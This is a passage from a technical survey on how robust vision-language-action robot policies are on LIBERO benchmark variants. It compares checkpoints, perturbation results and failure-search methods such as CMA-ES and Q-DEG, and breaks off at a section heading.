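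Newer policies still rely on LIBERO. *MINERVA*, from September 2026, trains and tests only on LIBERO. *VFlash*, from November 2026, keeps its vision-language model frozen and trains an action head of about 634 million parameters on the 40 standard LIBERO tasks. It then tests the policy unchanged on two altered versions of the benchmark, LIBERO-Plus (10,030 episodes) and LIBERO-PRO (8,000 episodes).

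### Why "the same model" can give different results

The same model name can refer to several sets of weights. Developers usually publish *base weights*, trained on a broad mix of data, and *fine-tuned weights* for a particular robot or benchmark. The choice between them can determine whether the policy works at all. For example, the Hugging Face page *pi05-base-pytorch* offers π0.5's base weights as a control for a test on LIBERO, where they are expected to score about zero.

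An audit that reports only "π0.5 on LIBERO" could also mean any of at least four separate fine-tunes. Physical Intelligence published one. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* used another, which RLinf had trained on all 130 LIBERO tasks and which succeeded in 381 of 400 episodes. The page with the ten-step figure above offers a third, trained for 100,000 steps. The fourth, *PI0.5 Four-Suite Few-Shot Model for LIBERO*, contains ten checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps from a single run, each with results from 2,000 episodes.

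The public version of π0.5 may also lack parts of the system in the original paper. According to *pi05 libero finetuned fixed*, a copy of a LeRobot model page, Physical Intelligence did not release the component that predicts subtasks. The LeRobot version has only the flow-matching action head. Failures of the LeRobot version are evidence about that head and the network behind it, and the full system might avoid some of them.

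Some developers fine-tune a separate checkpoint for each LIBERO suite instead of one for all four. *M2-VLA Checkpoints* has four folders, one per suite, each with its own action head and dataset statistics. *Anchor-Align* also lists its checkpoints by suite. A policy trained only on LIBERO-Spatial has only seen bowls being placed on plates, so it can ignore most of the instruction, whereas a policy trained on all four suites has to work out from the instruction or the scene which of 40 tasks it faces. If a tester removes the verb from the instruction, the LIBERO-Spatial policy may not change its behavior, but this would be weak evidence of how well it understands language.

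It isn't always clear which kind of checkpoint an audit used. Higham and colleagues say they chose checkpoints fine-tuned jointly on all suites, including for VLANeXt. But Wu and colleagues describe training VLANeXt on each suite separately, and the developers' code page, *VLANeXt*, offers checkpoints "for the four LIBERO or LIBERO-plus suites". The page also says these checkpoints do slightly better than the paper reports, because the paper gives averages. A tester who compares a perturbed run with the published baseline instead of a newly measured one would therefore slightly underestimate the drop in performance.

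**Cameras and robot state.** Wu and colleagues trained the same model with one camera overlooking the scene and again with an added wrist camera. The wrist camera raised its success rate from 91.8% to 97.6% on LIBERO-Spatial, and from 56.2% to 80.5% on the LIBERO-Plus version of that suite. Also giving the vision-language model the robot's state raised the LIBERO-Plus figure to 87.7%. So when a policy with two cameras beats one with a single camera in a perturbed scene, the extra camera may explain most of the gap. Some policies, such as *VFlash* on LIBERO, don't use the robot's state, so noise in the joint sensors' readings would not directly affect their inputs.

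**Action scaling.** A policy typically outputs numbers between −1 and 1, and the test harness converts them back to the units of the training data:

$$a = q_{\text{low}} + \frac{\tilde a + 1}{2}\,(q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}})$$

Here *ã* is the policy's output, and *q*_low and *q*_high are roughly the lowest and highest values of that action number in the fine-tuning data. If these values were −0.8 and 0.8 but the harness loads −0.4 and 0.4 from another dataset, every movement is half as long as it should be. This can be hard to notice because the policy keeps correcting itself using new images, so it may only look slow and run out of time. π0.5's base weights come without these statistics, so the uploader of *pi05-base-pytorch* had to use those from the LIBERO checkpoint.

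**Chunk length.** Chunk length can mean the number of actions the policy predicts or the number the harness executes before the next query, and both matter. In an early version of Wu and colleagues' model, predicting eight actions instead of one raised the success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 64.4% to 74.6%. But executing more actions per query means the policy goes longer without a new observation. At 20 commands per second, eight actions last 0.4 seconds, and a full *MINERVA* chunk of 16 lasts 0.8 seconds. If an object moves just after a query, the arm continues towards the old position until the next one. The π0.5 checkpoint in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* executes five actions per query and HyVLA executes seven, so the two would react to the same disturbance at different speeds.

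A policy can produce different results on the same seed even when its weights don't change. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* ran LingBot-VA several times on RoboTwin's can-in-basket task, and on 15 of 37 seeds the policy succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Across 40 other tasks, two passes with the same weights but different graphics cards and code versions gave the same result on 629 of 675 shared seeds. A single failure in one of these scenes is therefore weak evidence that the scene caused it.

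### What the audits leave out

The table includes no closed commercial policies. Companies that sell robots or robot models, such as Google DeepMind with Gemini Robotics, don't publish the weights of their main policies, so outsiders can't run gradient attacks on them and often can't run large black-box searches. The developers may well run such tests internally, but outsiders can't tell from public evidence whether these policies share the weaknesses of the open ones.

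Stacking and insertion are tested much less than pick-and-place. Sagar and Senanayake test 18 combinations of policy and task, but run their two large models, GR00T N1.5 and OpenVLA, only on Lift, in which the arm raises a cube. For stacking and threading, they use three small policies of 2 to 12 million parameters. They use five small policies on Square, in which the robot fits a nut over a peg, and these succeed 16% to 74% of the time with healthy motors. It is hard to measure a perturbation's effect on the weakest of the five, since it already fails 84% of the time.

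Public alternatives include LingBot-VA's RoboTwin checkpoint, which can stack bowls and blocks, and an ACT checkpoint on Hugging Face for a simulated two-arm insertion task. Another, XR-1's RoboDojo checkpoint, covers inserting tubes, but in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* it succeeded in only 16 of 40 episodes across that task and three others.

The reliance on checkpoints fine-tuned on LIBERO is a bigger problem for interpreting the results. As *MINERVA* points out, standard LIBERO tests a policy on the same scenes, tasks and instructions it was trained on. *MINERVA*'s own policies don't read instructions but look up the task in a table with one entry for each of the 40 tasks. A high score on LIBERO is therefore no evidence that a policy understands language. When a large VLA fails after a small change, the cause may be narrow fine-tuning on a few thousand similar demonstrations,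 and the same base weights might do better after fine-tuning on more varied data. Testing only the LIBERO checkpoint can't show whether the failure comes from the fine-tuning or the base model.

Testers also select policies by how well they perform. Higham and colleagues study how successful episodes change under perturbation, so they need policies that still succeed often. They left out several VLAs that do well on LIBERO but break down on LIBERO-Plus, and ran OpenVLA-OFT on only one suite. Their results therefore describe the more robust open policies. VLANeXt has an advantage on LIBERO-Plus because Wu and colleagues used scores from one of the benchmark's suites to choose between designs, over more than 500 experiments, though they never trained on its altered scenes.

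## What happens when a familiar scene is changed slightly?

Developers usually report LIBERO scores for four suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the suite with the two identical bowls, every task has the same objects in a different arrangement. In LIBERO-Object, the robot puts a different grocery item in a basket in each task. LIBERO-Goal has one scene and ten goals, such as putting the bowl on the stove or turning on the stove, so only the instruction specifies what to do. LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks, most of which combine two steps.

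Developers fine-tune a policy on demonstrations of these 40 tasks and then test it on the same 40. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) divides a task into the instruction, the surroundings, the objects, their starting positions and the goal. Only the starting positions differ between training and testing, by amounts the paper calls visually imperceptible. A policy could therefore score above 90% by storing 40 motions, choosing one based on the instruction and how the scene looks, and correcting it by a few centimetres. The score doesn't distinguish such a policy from one that can find the bowl anywhere on the table.

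### Signs of memorized motions

Zhou and colleagues looked for memorization in a task from LIBERO-Object, "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing usually stands, the policy grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing and put nothing in its place, the gripper still closed at the usual spot. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm moved almost exactly as before and picked up the dressing.

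These three examples are weaker evidence than they look. The policy has no way to refuse a task, so it must output some motion even when no correct one exists. Doing the usual task is a reasonable default when the instruction is meaningless.

Moving the object is a better test because the task can still be done. When the object was moved, the arm went to the old location even though the object was still in view. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its original position, which is 20 cm if the unit is MuJoCo's metre. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units.

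The resulting benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, tests five kinds of change: the look or size of objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task. Success rates fell sharply for all three models when objects were moved or the task changed. In the Goal suite with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes and the other two in none. The effects of the other three changes varied by model and suite. The drop from above 90% to 0.0% in the paper's abstract thus describes the worst cases, not an average.

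Changing the task also goes beyond a slight change to a familiar scene, because the robot has to do something else. A failure there shows that the policy can't recombine what it has learned. In a simple example from Zhou and colleagues, the policy could put the bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both.

### Seven factors and 10,030 cases

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. They generated 500 variants for each combination of suite and change, 14,000 in all, and removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved. The remaining 10,030 make up the benchmark.

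The changes vary widely in size. The camera overlooking the scene turns by 2° to 10°, moves back to as much as twice its original distance, or travels 15° to 75° around the scene. A camera that has moved 75° shows the table from a different side, although the paper's abstract calls its perturbations modest. The robot's joints start 0.1 to 0.5 radians (6° to 29°) away from their usual angles. Other cases add objects, move the target, change light or textures, reword the instruction, or blur the image.

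| Model | Original | Camera | Robot's start pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
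| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

The table gives success rates in percent for six of the ten models. Across all ten, moving the camera lowered the success rate by an average of 62 percentage points, and changing the robot's start pose lowered it by 60. Four of the ten are versions of OpenVLA-OFT or build on it, so these averages partly describe one family of models.

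OpenVLA-OFT lost 37 points when the camera moved, and the version without a wrist camera lost 79. Only the overview camera moves, so a policy with a wrist camera still gets one familiar view. Fei and colleagues confirmed that this view helps by blacking out the overview image. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. When both images were black, success fell almost to zero.

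The policies therefore don't replay motions blindly, but they may still recognize the scene and retrieve a stored motion, since a policy that did this would also fail in the dark. The layout cases are more informative. Five of the models, including π0, lost little when Fei and colleagues added irrelevant objects, but their success rates dropped sharply when the target's position changed. This agrees with the displacement test in LIBERO-PRO. The models had learned to ignore clutter, but they depended on the target being roughly where it was in the demonstrations.

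Fei and colleagues also sorted the cases into five levels by how many of four models solved them. No model solved any case at the hardest level, so their results can't show that these cases are feasible. Removing easy cases also makes the benchmark harder than a random sample, though the effect seems small. OpenVLA-OFT's average over the seven factors fell from 72.9% in the first measurement to 71.4% on the final benchmark.

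Real scenes often differ in several ways at once. To find out whether losses simply multiply, Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each of six changes and with each pair. They define a gap for every pair of changes, which simplifies to:

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}\,s_{00} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{01}+s_{10}+s_{11})^2}$$

Here $s_{00}$ is the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ are the rates with only one of them, and $s_{11}$ is the rate with both. If each change alone leaves 80% of the original success, independent effects would leave 64% under both, and the gap would be zero. A negative gap in this example means less than 64% remains. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative gaps, so tests of one factor at a time overestimate how well this policy handles two.

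### Do the policies read the instruction?

Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' scores by 25 points on average, a smaller drop than for any other factor except the background. Some new wordings were odd. For example, "Push the plate to the front of the stove" became a request to propel "the flat surface used for holding food" towards the cooking area.

Fei and colleagues suspected that the models tolerated this because they hardly used the instruction. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success on LIBERO-Object barely changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, and the arm typically went for the original object. They conclude that almost all the models ignore the instruction.

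This is convincing for LIBERO-Object, where the scene reveals the task, but less so for the other suites. Fei and colleagues report that an empty instruction significantly reduces performance only on LIBERO-Long. The lack of a significant drop on LIBERO-Goal is hard to explain, because its ten tasks share one scene.

Higham and colleagues later ran two newer policies, π0.5 and VLANeXt, on the LIBERO-Plus cases, and the results suggest that these policies do use the instruction when they need it. With reworded instructions, π0.5 fell from 99.2% to 70.6% on LIBERO-Goal but lost at most ten points on any other suite. VLANeXt lost 48 points on LIBERO-Goal and 16 on LIBERO-Object. A policy that ignored language couldn't have done well on LIBERO-Goal with the original wording, and it wouldn't be most sensitive to rewording in the one suite where the scene doesn't indicate the task. So a small loss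 from rewording can mean good language understanding or none, depending on whether the scene already determines the task.

### Are the higher scores of 2026 robustness?

Much of the loss that Fei and colleagues measured in 2025 has disappeared within about a year. The best of the ten models they tested, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Higham and colleagues cite published averages of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 scored 80.0% without training on the altered scenes, compared with 96.8% on standard LIBERO. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also reports scores above earlier baselines after training only on standard LIBERO.

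Fei and colleagues themselves showed that training aimed at the benchmark can produce such gains. They replayed the original demonstrations in altered scenes, kept the successful replays, and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 of them. Its average success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera, it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training views differed from the test views by only 5°. The policy improved mostly on the kinds of changes included in the new data. When the robot's start pose changed, the only one of the seven factors left out, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

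VLANeXt's score is a milder case, since Wu and colleagues used LIBERO-Plus only to choose between designs, after standard scores had levelled off. An early version succeeded in 85.4% of standard LIBERO-Spatial episodes but only 5.1% when the camera moved.

The independent rerun by Higham and colleagues also did not reproduce the published figure for VLANeXt. Their results average about 77% over the four suites, against the published 83.9%. The difference may come from their choice of a checkpoint trained jointly on all suites. Their results for π0.5 average about 86%, which matches the published figure.

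π0.5 is harder to dismiss as a product of the benchmark. Physical Intelligence published its design in April 2025, six months before LIBERO-Plus appeared. In the rerun it succeeded in about 80% of the cases with a changed start pose, where the best of the ten older models on the final benchmark, UniVLA, had 46%. Broader training data before fine-tuning is a plausible cause, but nobody has isolated it in these comparisons.

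This is progress on the seven factors, but it doesn't fully carry over to other changes. Models called π0.5 scored 63% on a newer benchmark, LIBERO-MOR, and 38% on LIBERO-Goal with moved objects. Even within LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 succeeded in only 49% of the LIBERO-Long cases with a moved camera.

Small differences between published scores mean little unless the protocols match. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus (1,506 cases, with one rollout each). At success rates near 85%, a two-point difference between two models is within sampling error for a sample of that size, but not for the full benchmark. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) runs 20 episodes per task on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 50 in the original study.

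### Changes in the middle of an episode

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus change the scene before the episode starts. LIBERO-MAX, whose paired runs an earlier section described, changes it while the arm approaches an object. Zhang, Jin and colleagues use eight events, with 1,000 cases each:

- The target or its destination moves.
- The overview camera shifts, or noise and a partial obstruction appear in the image.
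- The lighting changes, the colours change, or five irrelevant objects appear.
- An obstacle appears near the target.

Success rates fell for all fourteen policies, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. π0.5 fell from 79.7% to 65.7%, and the best policy, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. Even without an event, success rates are lower than on standard LIBERO because the starting scenes come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO.

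SmolVLA lost the fewest percentage points of success, but it is one of the least robust policies. It succeeded in only 26.1% of cases without an event, and the events turned 56.1% of those successes into failures, compared with 20.8% for MolmoAct2. A policy that rarely succeeds has few successes to lose, so reports should always give the drop in points alongside the success rate without events.

Moving the target lowered scores the most for eleven of the fourteen policies. Across policies, the two relocation events lowered scores by 21 to 52 points and the two image events by 13 to 50. The changes of light, colour and clutter together lowered scores by 1 to 16 points, and the obstacle by 2 to 8.

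A policy could fail after a camera shift because the new view is unfamiliar, or because the change interrupts a motion already under way. Zhang, Jin and colleagues distinguished these causes by also applying the shift before the first image.

| Policy | No shift | Shift at the start | Shift during the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

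An early shift hurt these three policies more than a late one. The unfamiliar view was the main problem, and a late shift let the arm make some progress first. HiMem-WAM's average stayed the same, but 66 of its successes became failures and 67 failures became successes.

Stale actions from the current chunk explain only part of the drop in success. π0.5 typically executed two more old actions before it received a new image. But when Zhang, Jin and colleagues varied the number of actions between queries for four policies, success with an event stayed 11 to 23 points below success without one. X-VLA did worse when queried more often, succeeding in 10.8% of the changed cases with two actions per query and 39.2% with sixteen.

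Some of the changed cases may no longer be solvable. All 8,000 passed the automated scene checks described earlier, but the human feasibility audit is incomplete, and no reference controller completed the tasks after the events. This uncertainty matters most for the moved targets, because the arm has to start a new reach with less time left.

### Faults in the robot's own signals

A robot can also fail in an unchanged scene because a sensor reading is wrong or a command arrives late. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) test such faults along with changes to the image, the instruction and the scene. They run each model on 40 tasks with five seeds each, both without perturbations (200 episodes) and under each of 22 perturbations at three strengths (13,200 episodes).

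The seven models scored 79% to 97% on the clean episodes and 40% to 63% on the perturbed ones. Covering part of the image was the most damaging change, and the models kept on average only 33% of their clean success rate. They kept 39% when the reported gripper pose contained errors, 48% when actions were delayed, and 78% when an extra object was added to the scene.

Models differed widely within these averages. Under motion blur, UniVLA kept 2% of its clean success, while the most tolerant model kept 69%. OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% when the instruction also contained competing content, but about 65% under the other language changes. This is further evidence that OpenVLA-OFT does not ignore language. However, its success collapsed at even the mildest strength of this change, and Chen, Li and colleagues mention instruction formatting as one thing to examine.

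Some of the overall loss may not come from the perturbations. The model TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its success rate in unperturbed scenes under motion blur at all three strengths. π0.5 kept 76.8% under brightness changes and the same share under added shadows, but it lost only about two points to light changes in the rerun of LIBERO-Plus.

Because the loss doesn't grow with the strength of the change, something in the test may be lowering success by a fixed amount, possibly the time limit. Chen, Li and colleagues state a limit of 220 steps for every episode, while Physical Intelligence's script allows 520 for LIBERO-Long. If most LIBERO-Long episodes ran out of time, success couldn't rise much above 75%, and 76.8% of π0.5's 97% clean rate is 74.5%. But the same limit should then have lowered the clean rate too. Until someone explains this, the differences between LIBERO-MOR's perturbations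 are more reliable than the size of the overall drop.

### Do world action models do better?

World action models also predict future video, so they might cope better with unfamiliar scenes. The robustness study *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this question, and Higham and colleagues cite it as the source for π0.5's 85.7%.

Neither VLAs nor world action models are clearly better on the LIBERO variants. On LIBERO-Plus, *ResWAM* (2026) lists two world action models, LingBot-VA at 69.5% and Cosmos-Policy at 71.5%, well below the VLA π0.5. But *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own world action model, 2.1 points above π0.5. That model did best with changed start poses, at 96.2%, and was weaker on camera shifts and large rearrangements. In LIBERO-MAX, VLAs took the first three places and world action models the next two, and the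 rest of the ranking was mixed.

World action models can look more or less robust than VLAs depending on which models are compared. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 22 changes made before the episode starts. On LIBERO-Goal, two world action models, Cosmos-Policy and LingBot-VA, averaged 68% and 62% success over these changes, while the VLA OpenVLA-OFT averaged 51%. OpenVLA-OFT failed every episode under seven of the 22 changes, whereas Cosmos-Policy had some successes under all of them. The world action models did better here, but the VLA they were compared with dates from 2025.

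*Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that world action models often disturb irrelevant objects less and make more progress with the target, but it describes this evidence as associative, not causal. The models in all these comparisons also differ in size, training data and number of cameras, so none isolates the effect of predicting video.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

Nearly all of these results come from the same 40 LIBERO tasks. The original Colosseum benchmark used another simulator, RLBench, and varied the layout, background, lighting and camera. Its successor, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), targets VLAs. According to Higham and colleagues, it covers visual, language and action perturbations and again measures the loss of task success.

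The next table compares the LIBERO studies. The LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MAX columns give losses in percentage points, and the last column gives the average share of clean success lost. The π0.5 column averages the four suites in the rerun by Higham and colleagues. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Change | LIBERO-PRO (3 models) | LIBERO-Plus (10 models) | LIBERO-Plus (π0.5) | LIBERO-MAX (14 policies) | LIBERO-MOR (7 models) |
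|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | – | 62 | 29 | 13–50, with image noise | – |
| Robot's start pose | – | 60 | 18 | – | – |
| Image noise or blur | – | 40 | 9 | 13–50, with camera | 54% (motion blur) |
| Objects moved | near-total loss | 30, with added objects | 10, with added objects | 21–52 | – |
| Objects added | – | 30, with moved objects | 10, with moved objects | 1–16, with light and colour | 22% |
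| Instruction | varies | 25 | 11 | – | 44% |
| Light | varies | 30 | 2 | 1–16, with colour and clutter | – |
| Background | varies | 23 | 2 | – | – |
| Reported gripper pose | – | – | – | – | 61% |
| Delayed actions | – | – | – | – | 52% |

The studies broadly agree that moving the camera or target lowers performance more than changing the lighting or adding clutter. They differ on how much moving an object matters: LIBERO-PRO reports a near-total loss of performance, while LIBERO-Plus reports a 30-point drop. This is partly because LIBERO-Plus averages the results for moved targets with those for added objects, which many models tolerate.

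The ranking also depends on how large the testers made each change, and camera angle and brightness have no common scale. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues reduced their camera shift to a quarter of its original size, X-VLA's success rate with the shift in place from the start rose from 1.3% to 36.0%.

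## How can a search find the scenes in which a policy fails?

The size of the changes also matters when a tester draws scenes at random. A good policy succeeds in almost every scene drawn from a narrow range of changes and fails in almost every scene drawn from a wide one, so the tester learns very little from most rollouts.

Zhao and colleagues measured this on LIBERO-Spatial. They drew scenes uniformly from the full valid range of 25 parameters, ran each scene four times, and counted only scenes in which the policy failed at least once and succeeded at least once. With 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes, they found an average of 0 such scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. The policies usually failed all four rollouts. When Zhao and colleagues instead drew scenes close to the default layout, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 rarely failed.

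Random sampling can also miss a failure that occurs only with a rare combination of parameters, as in the stacking example. A search can reduce both problems because it uses the results of earlier rollouts to choose which parameters to test next.

### Earlier searches in aviation and control

Engineers used such searches on aircraft and cars before they used them on robot arms. In *falsification*, the tester writes a safety requirement as a number that becomes negative when the system violates it, such as the distance between two aircraft minus the required minimum. An optimizer then looks for conditions that make the number negative. *Adaptive stress testing*, which researchers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, treats the search as a sequence of decisions. At each time step an agent picks a disturbance. It is rewarded for causing a failure and for choosing probable disturbances,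 so it learns to find likely paths to failure.

*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) uses a related idea to look for failures of learned controllers within the conditions they were trained on.

Most searches on manipulation policies leave out the probability term. They also get less information from each trial than falsification does. LIBERO's check returns only success or failure, so a near miss and a complete miss get the same result.

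The parameters can describe almost anything the tester can change in the simulator. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* searches over object shapes, and Zhang and colleagues search for the most dangerous place to put one risky object.

### CMA-ES and its repeated failures

The *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (CMA-ES) is a standard optimizer for problems without gradients. It keeps a normal distribution over scenes and draws a batch of *B* scenes from it in each round:

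$$\theta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(m,\ \sigma^2 C), \qquad i = 1, \dots, B$$

Here *m* is the scene at the centre of the distribution, σ is the overall step size, and the covariance matrix *C* sets the shape of the cloud of samples. The tester runs the policy in each scene and ranks the scenes by failure rate. CMA-ES then moves the centre to a weighted average of the μ highest-ranked scenes:

$$m \leftarrow \sum_{j=1}^{\mu} w_j\, \theta_{(j)}, \qquad \sum_{j} w_j = 1$$

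It also stretches the cloud in the directions that led to high scores. If a policy fails mostly when the bowl is far to the left and the lamp is low, later batches will vary these two parameters together. The step size grows while the centre keeps moving in the same direction and shrinks when the centre moves back and forth.

This works well for finding one bad scene but poorly for finding many different ones. Once the cloud reaches a region where the policy often fails, nearby scenes score just as high, so the score doesn't move the search elsewhere. A tester who wants 100 failures may get 100 versions of the same misplaced bowl and miss a separate weakness to a tilted camera.

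### Keeping one failure per cell

*Quality-diversity search* keeps a map of results, called an *archive*. The tester chooses a few features that describe how scenes or behaviours differ and divides the space of those features into cells. For each cell, the algorithm remembers the worst failure found so far. A new scene counts if its cell is empty or if it has a higher failure rate than the scene already there. The objective adds up the best result from every occupied cell:

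$$\sum_{\text{cell}}\ \max_{\theta_i \in \text{cell}}\ \hat P^{\text{fail}}(\theta_i)$$

Finding the same failure again in the same cell adds nothing to this sum. The search can also create new scenes from old ones, so a mild failure may lead to a serious one that the search would not have reached from the default layout.

The chosen features determine which scenes count as different. If the archive's axes were the bowl's position and the camera angle, its scenes would vary in both but could all contain the same lamp.

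### Q-DEG, step by step

Zhao and colleagues published their quality-diversity method, Q-DEG, in October 2026. It uses CMA-ES to propose scenes but changes the score that CMA-ES receives.

**Proposing and repairing scenes.** Six of the 25 parameters describe the camera's pose, three the lamp's position, six the colours and ten the horizontal positions of five objects. If a proposed scene doesn't match the instruction, an optimizer looks for the smallest change that restores the required relations between objects. Q-DEG subtracts the squared size of this repair from the scene's score, so CMA-ES gradually proposes fewer invalid layouts.

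If each scene gets four rollouts and scores zero when all four fail, the only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

To place a scene on the map, Q-DEG reads the policy's activations just before the action decoder at the start of each rollout and averages them over the four rollouts. This gives 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces them to two numbers that capture about half of the variation. Q-DEG divides the resulting plane into a 100-by-100 grid of cells.

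π0.5 generates each action starting from random noise, which would also change the activations. Zhao and colleagues therefore compute the activations in a separate pass that starts from zeros and doesn't affect what the robot does.

This map groups scenes by how the policy first processes them, not by how it fails. Two scenes with similar first images share a cell even if the gripper misses the bowl in one and drops it in the other. Two scenes that look different can fill separate cells even if the policy makes the same mistake in both.

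**Raising the threshold.** With so few possible scores, many scenes tie, and CMA-ES learns little from ties. Q-DEG therefore gives each cell a threshold *t*, which starts at zero. A scene's score is its failure rate minus the threshold, and the threshold then rises a little:

$$\Delta = \hat P^{\text{fail}} - t, \qquad t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha \max(\hat P^{\text{fail}}, t)$$

Zhao and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.1. Suppose three scenes land in the same cell and none needed repair:

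| Scene | Failure rate | Threshold before | Score | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.425 | 0.1175 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.1175 | 0.6325 | 0.1808 |

If Q-DEG scored only improvements over the worst failure so far, scene 3 would score zero. With the threshold, it still scores something, but less than scene 1 did. After four scenes with a failure rate of 0.75 in one cell, a fifth would score 0.49, slightly less than a scene with a failure rate of 0.5 in an empty cell, so the search then does better to look in other cells.

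When no scene in a batch beats its threshold, Q-DEG picks an occupied cell and restarts CMA-ES from the worst scene there.

Q-DEG also collects data for retraining the policy. It keeps only the shortest successful rollout from each scene with at least one failure and one success, because several different solutions for the same scene could teach the policy conflicting actions. Zhao and colleagues add 10% of the original demonstrations to limit forgetting, then fine-tune the policy by behaviour cloning, without having to record new demonstrations.

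### What Q-DEG found

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two other methods on LIBERO-Spatial, giving each method 3,200 rollouts. One drew scenes at random near the default layout, and the other ran CMA-ES on the failure rate alone. All three found hundreds of scenes in which a policy sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but its scenes clustered around a few layouts. For π0.5, the most robust of the three policies, Q-DEG found more scenes than either other method.

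Q-DEG's scenes were also the most varied for all three policies, as measured by the image-recognition model DINOv2 on each scene's first camera image. This measure only covers how the scenes looked, so it doesn't show that the policies failed in different ways.

The random baseline was also quite narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for every parameter, or 2 cm for an object's position, while the uniform samples covered the entire valid range. Zhao and colleagues tested no random distribution of intermediate width, although one might have found many more useful scenes.

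The next table gives success rates in percent after fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues held back 20% of each method's scenes for this test and ran each one four times.

| Policy | Fine-tuned on | Default tasks | Random scenes | CMA-ES scenes | Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | nothing more | 96.8 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 54.8 |
| | random | 68.6 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 51.3 |
| | CMA-ES | 82.6 | 37.8 | 24.8 | 36.9 |
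| | Q-DEG | 89.6 | 48.7 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | nothing more | 96.2 | 56.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |
| | random | 94.8 | 82.3 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| | CMA-ES | 86.7 | 68.8 | 48.3 | 55.6 |
| | Q-DEG | 93.8 | 78.1 | 75.8 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | nothing more | 98.4 | 77.4 | 55.0 | 38.0 |
| | random | 85.6 | 78.0 | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| | CMA-ES | 93.6 | 83.3 | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| | Q-DEG | 95.6 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 81.8 |

Fine-tuning on Q-DEG's data improved all three policies on all three sets of difficult scenes, but by very different amounts. On Q-DEG's own scenes, π0.5 gained 44 percentage points and π0-FAST gained one. π0-FAST also lost seven points on the default tasks.

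The evidence that diversity helps is strongest for OpenVLA-OFT. CMA-ES and Q-DEG found similar numbers of scenes for it, but training on Q-DEG's data gave an average of 79% over the four columns, compared with 65% for CMA-ES. For π0.5, the averages were 81% for Q-DEG and 79% for CMA-ES, and Q-DEG also had more scenes to train on, so that comparison is weak evidence about diversity.

Wide uniform sampling had a poor yield of scenes, but further fine-tuning π0.5 on its data raised the policy's average over the same four columns from 67% to 76%, more than half of Q-DEG's gain. As policies become more robust, fewer scenes in a wide random sample end in complete failure, and a search's advantage may shrink.

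Some of the scenes may also be ones in which a mostly reliable policy failed by chance. A later section covers this problem and ROBOGATE's method of sampling near the boundary between success and failure.

### Learning from failures and testing on a real arm

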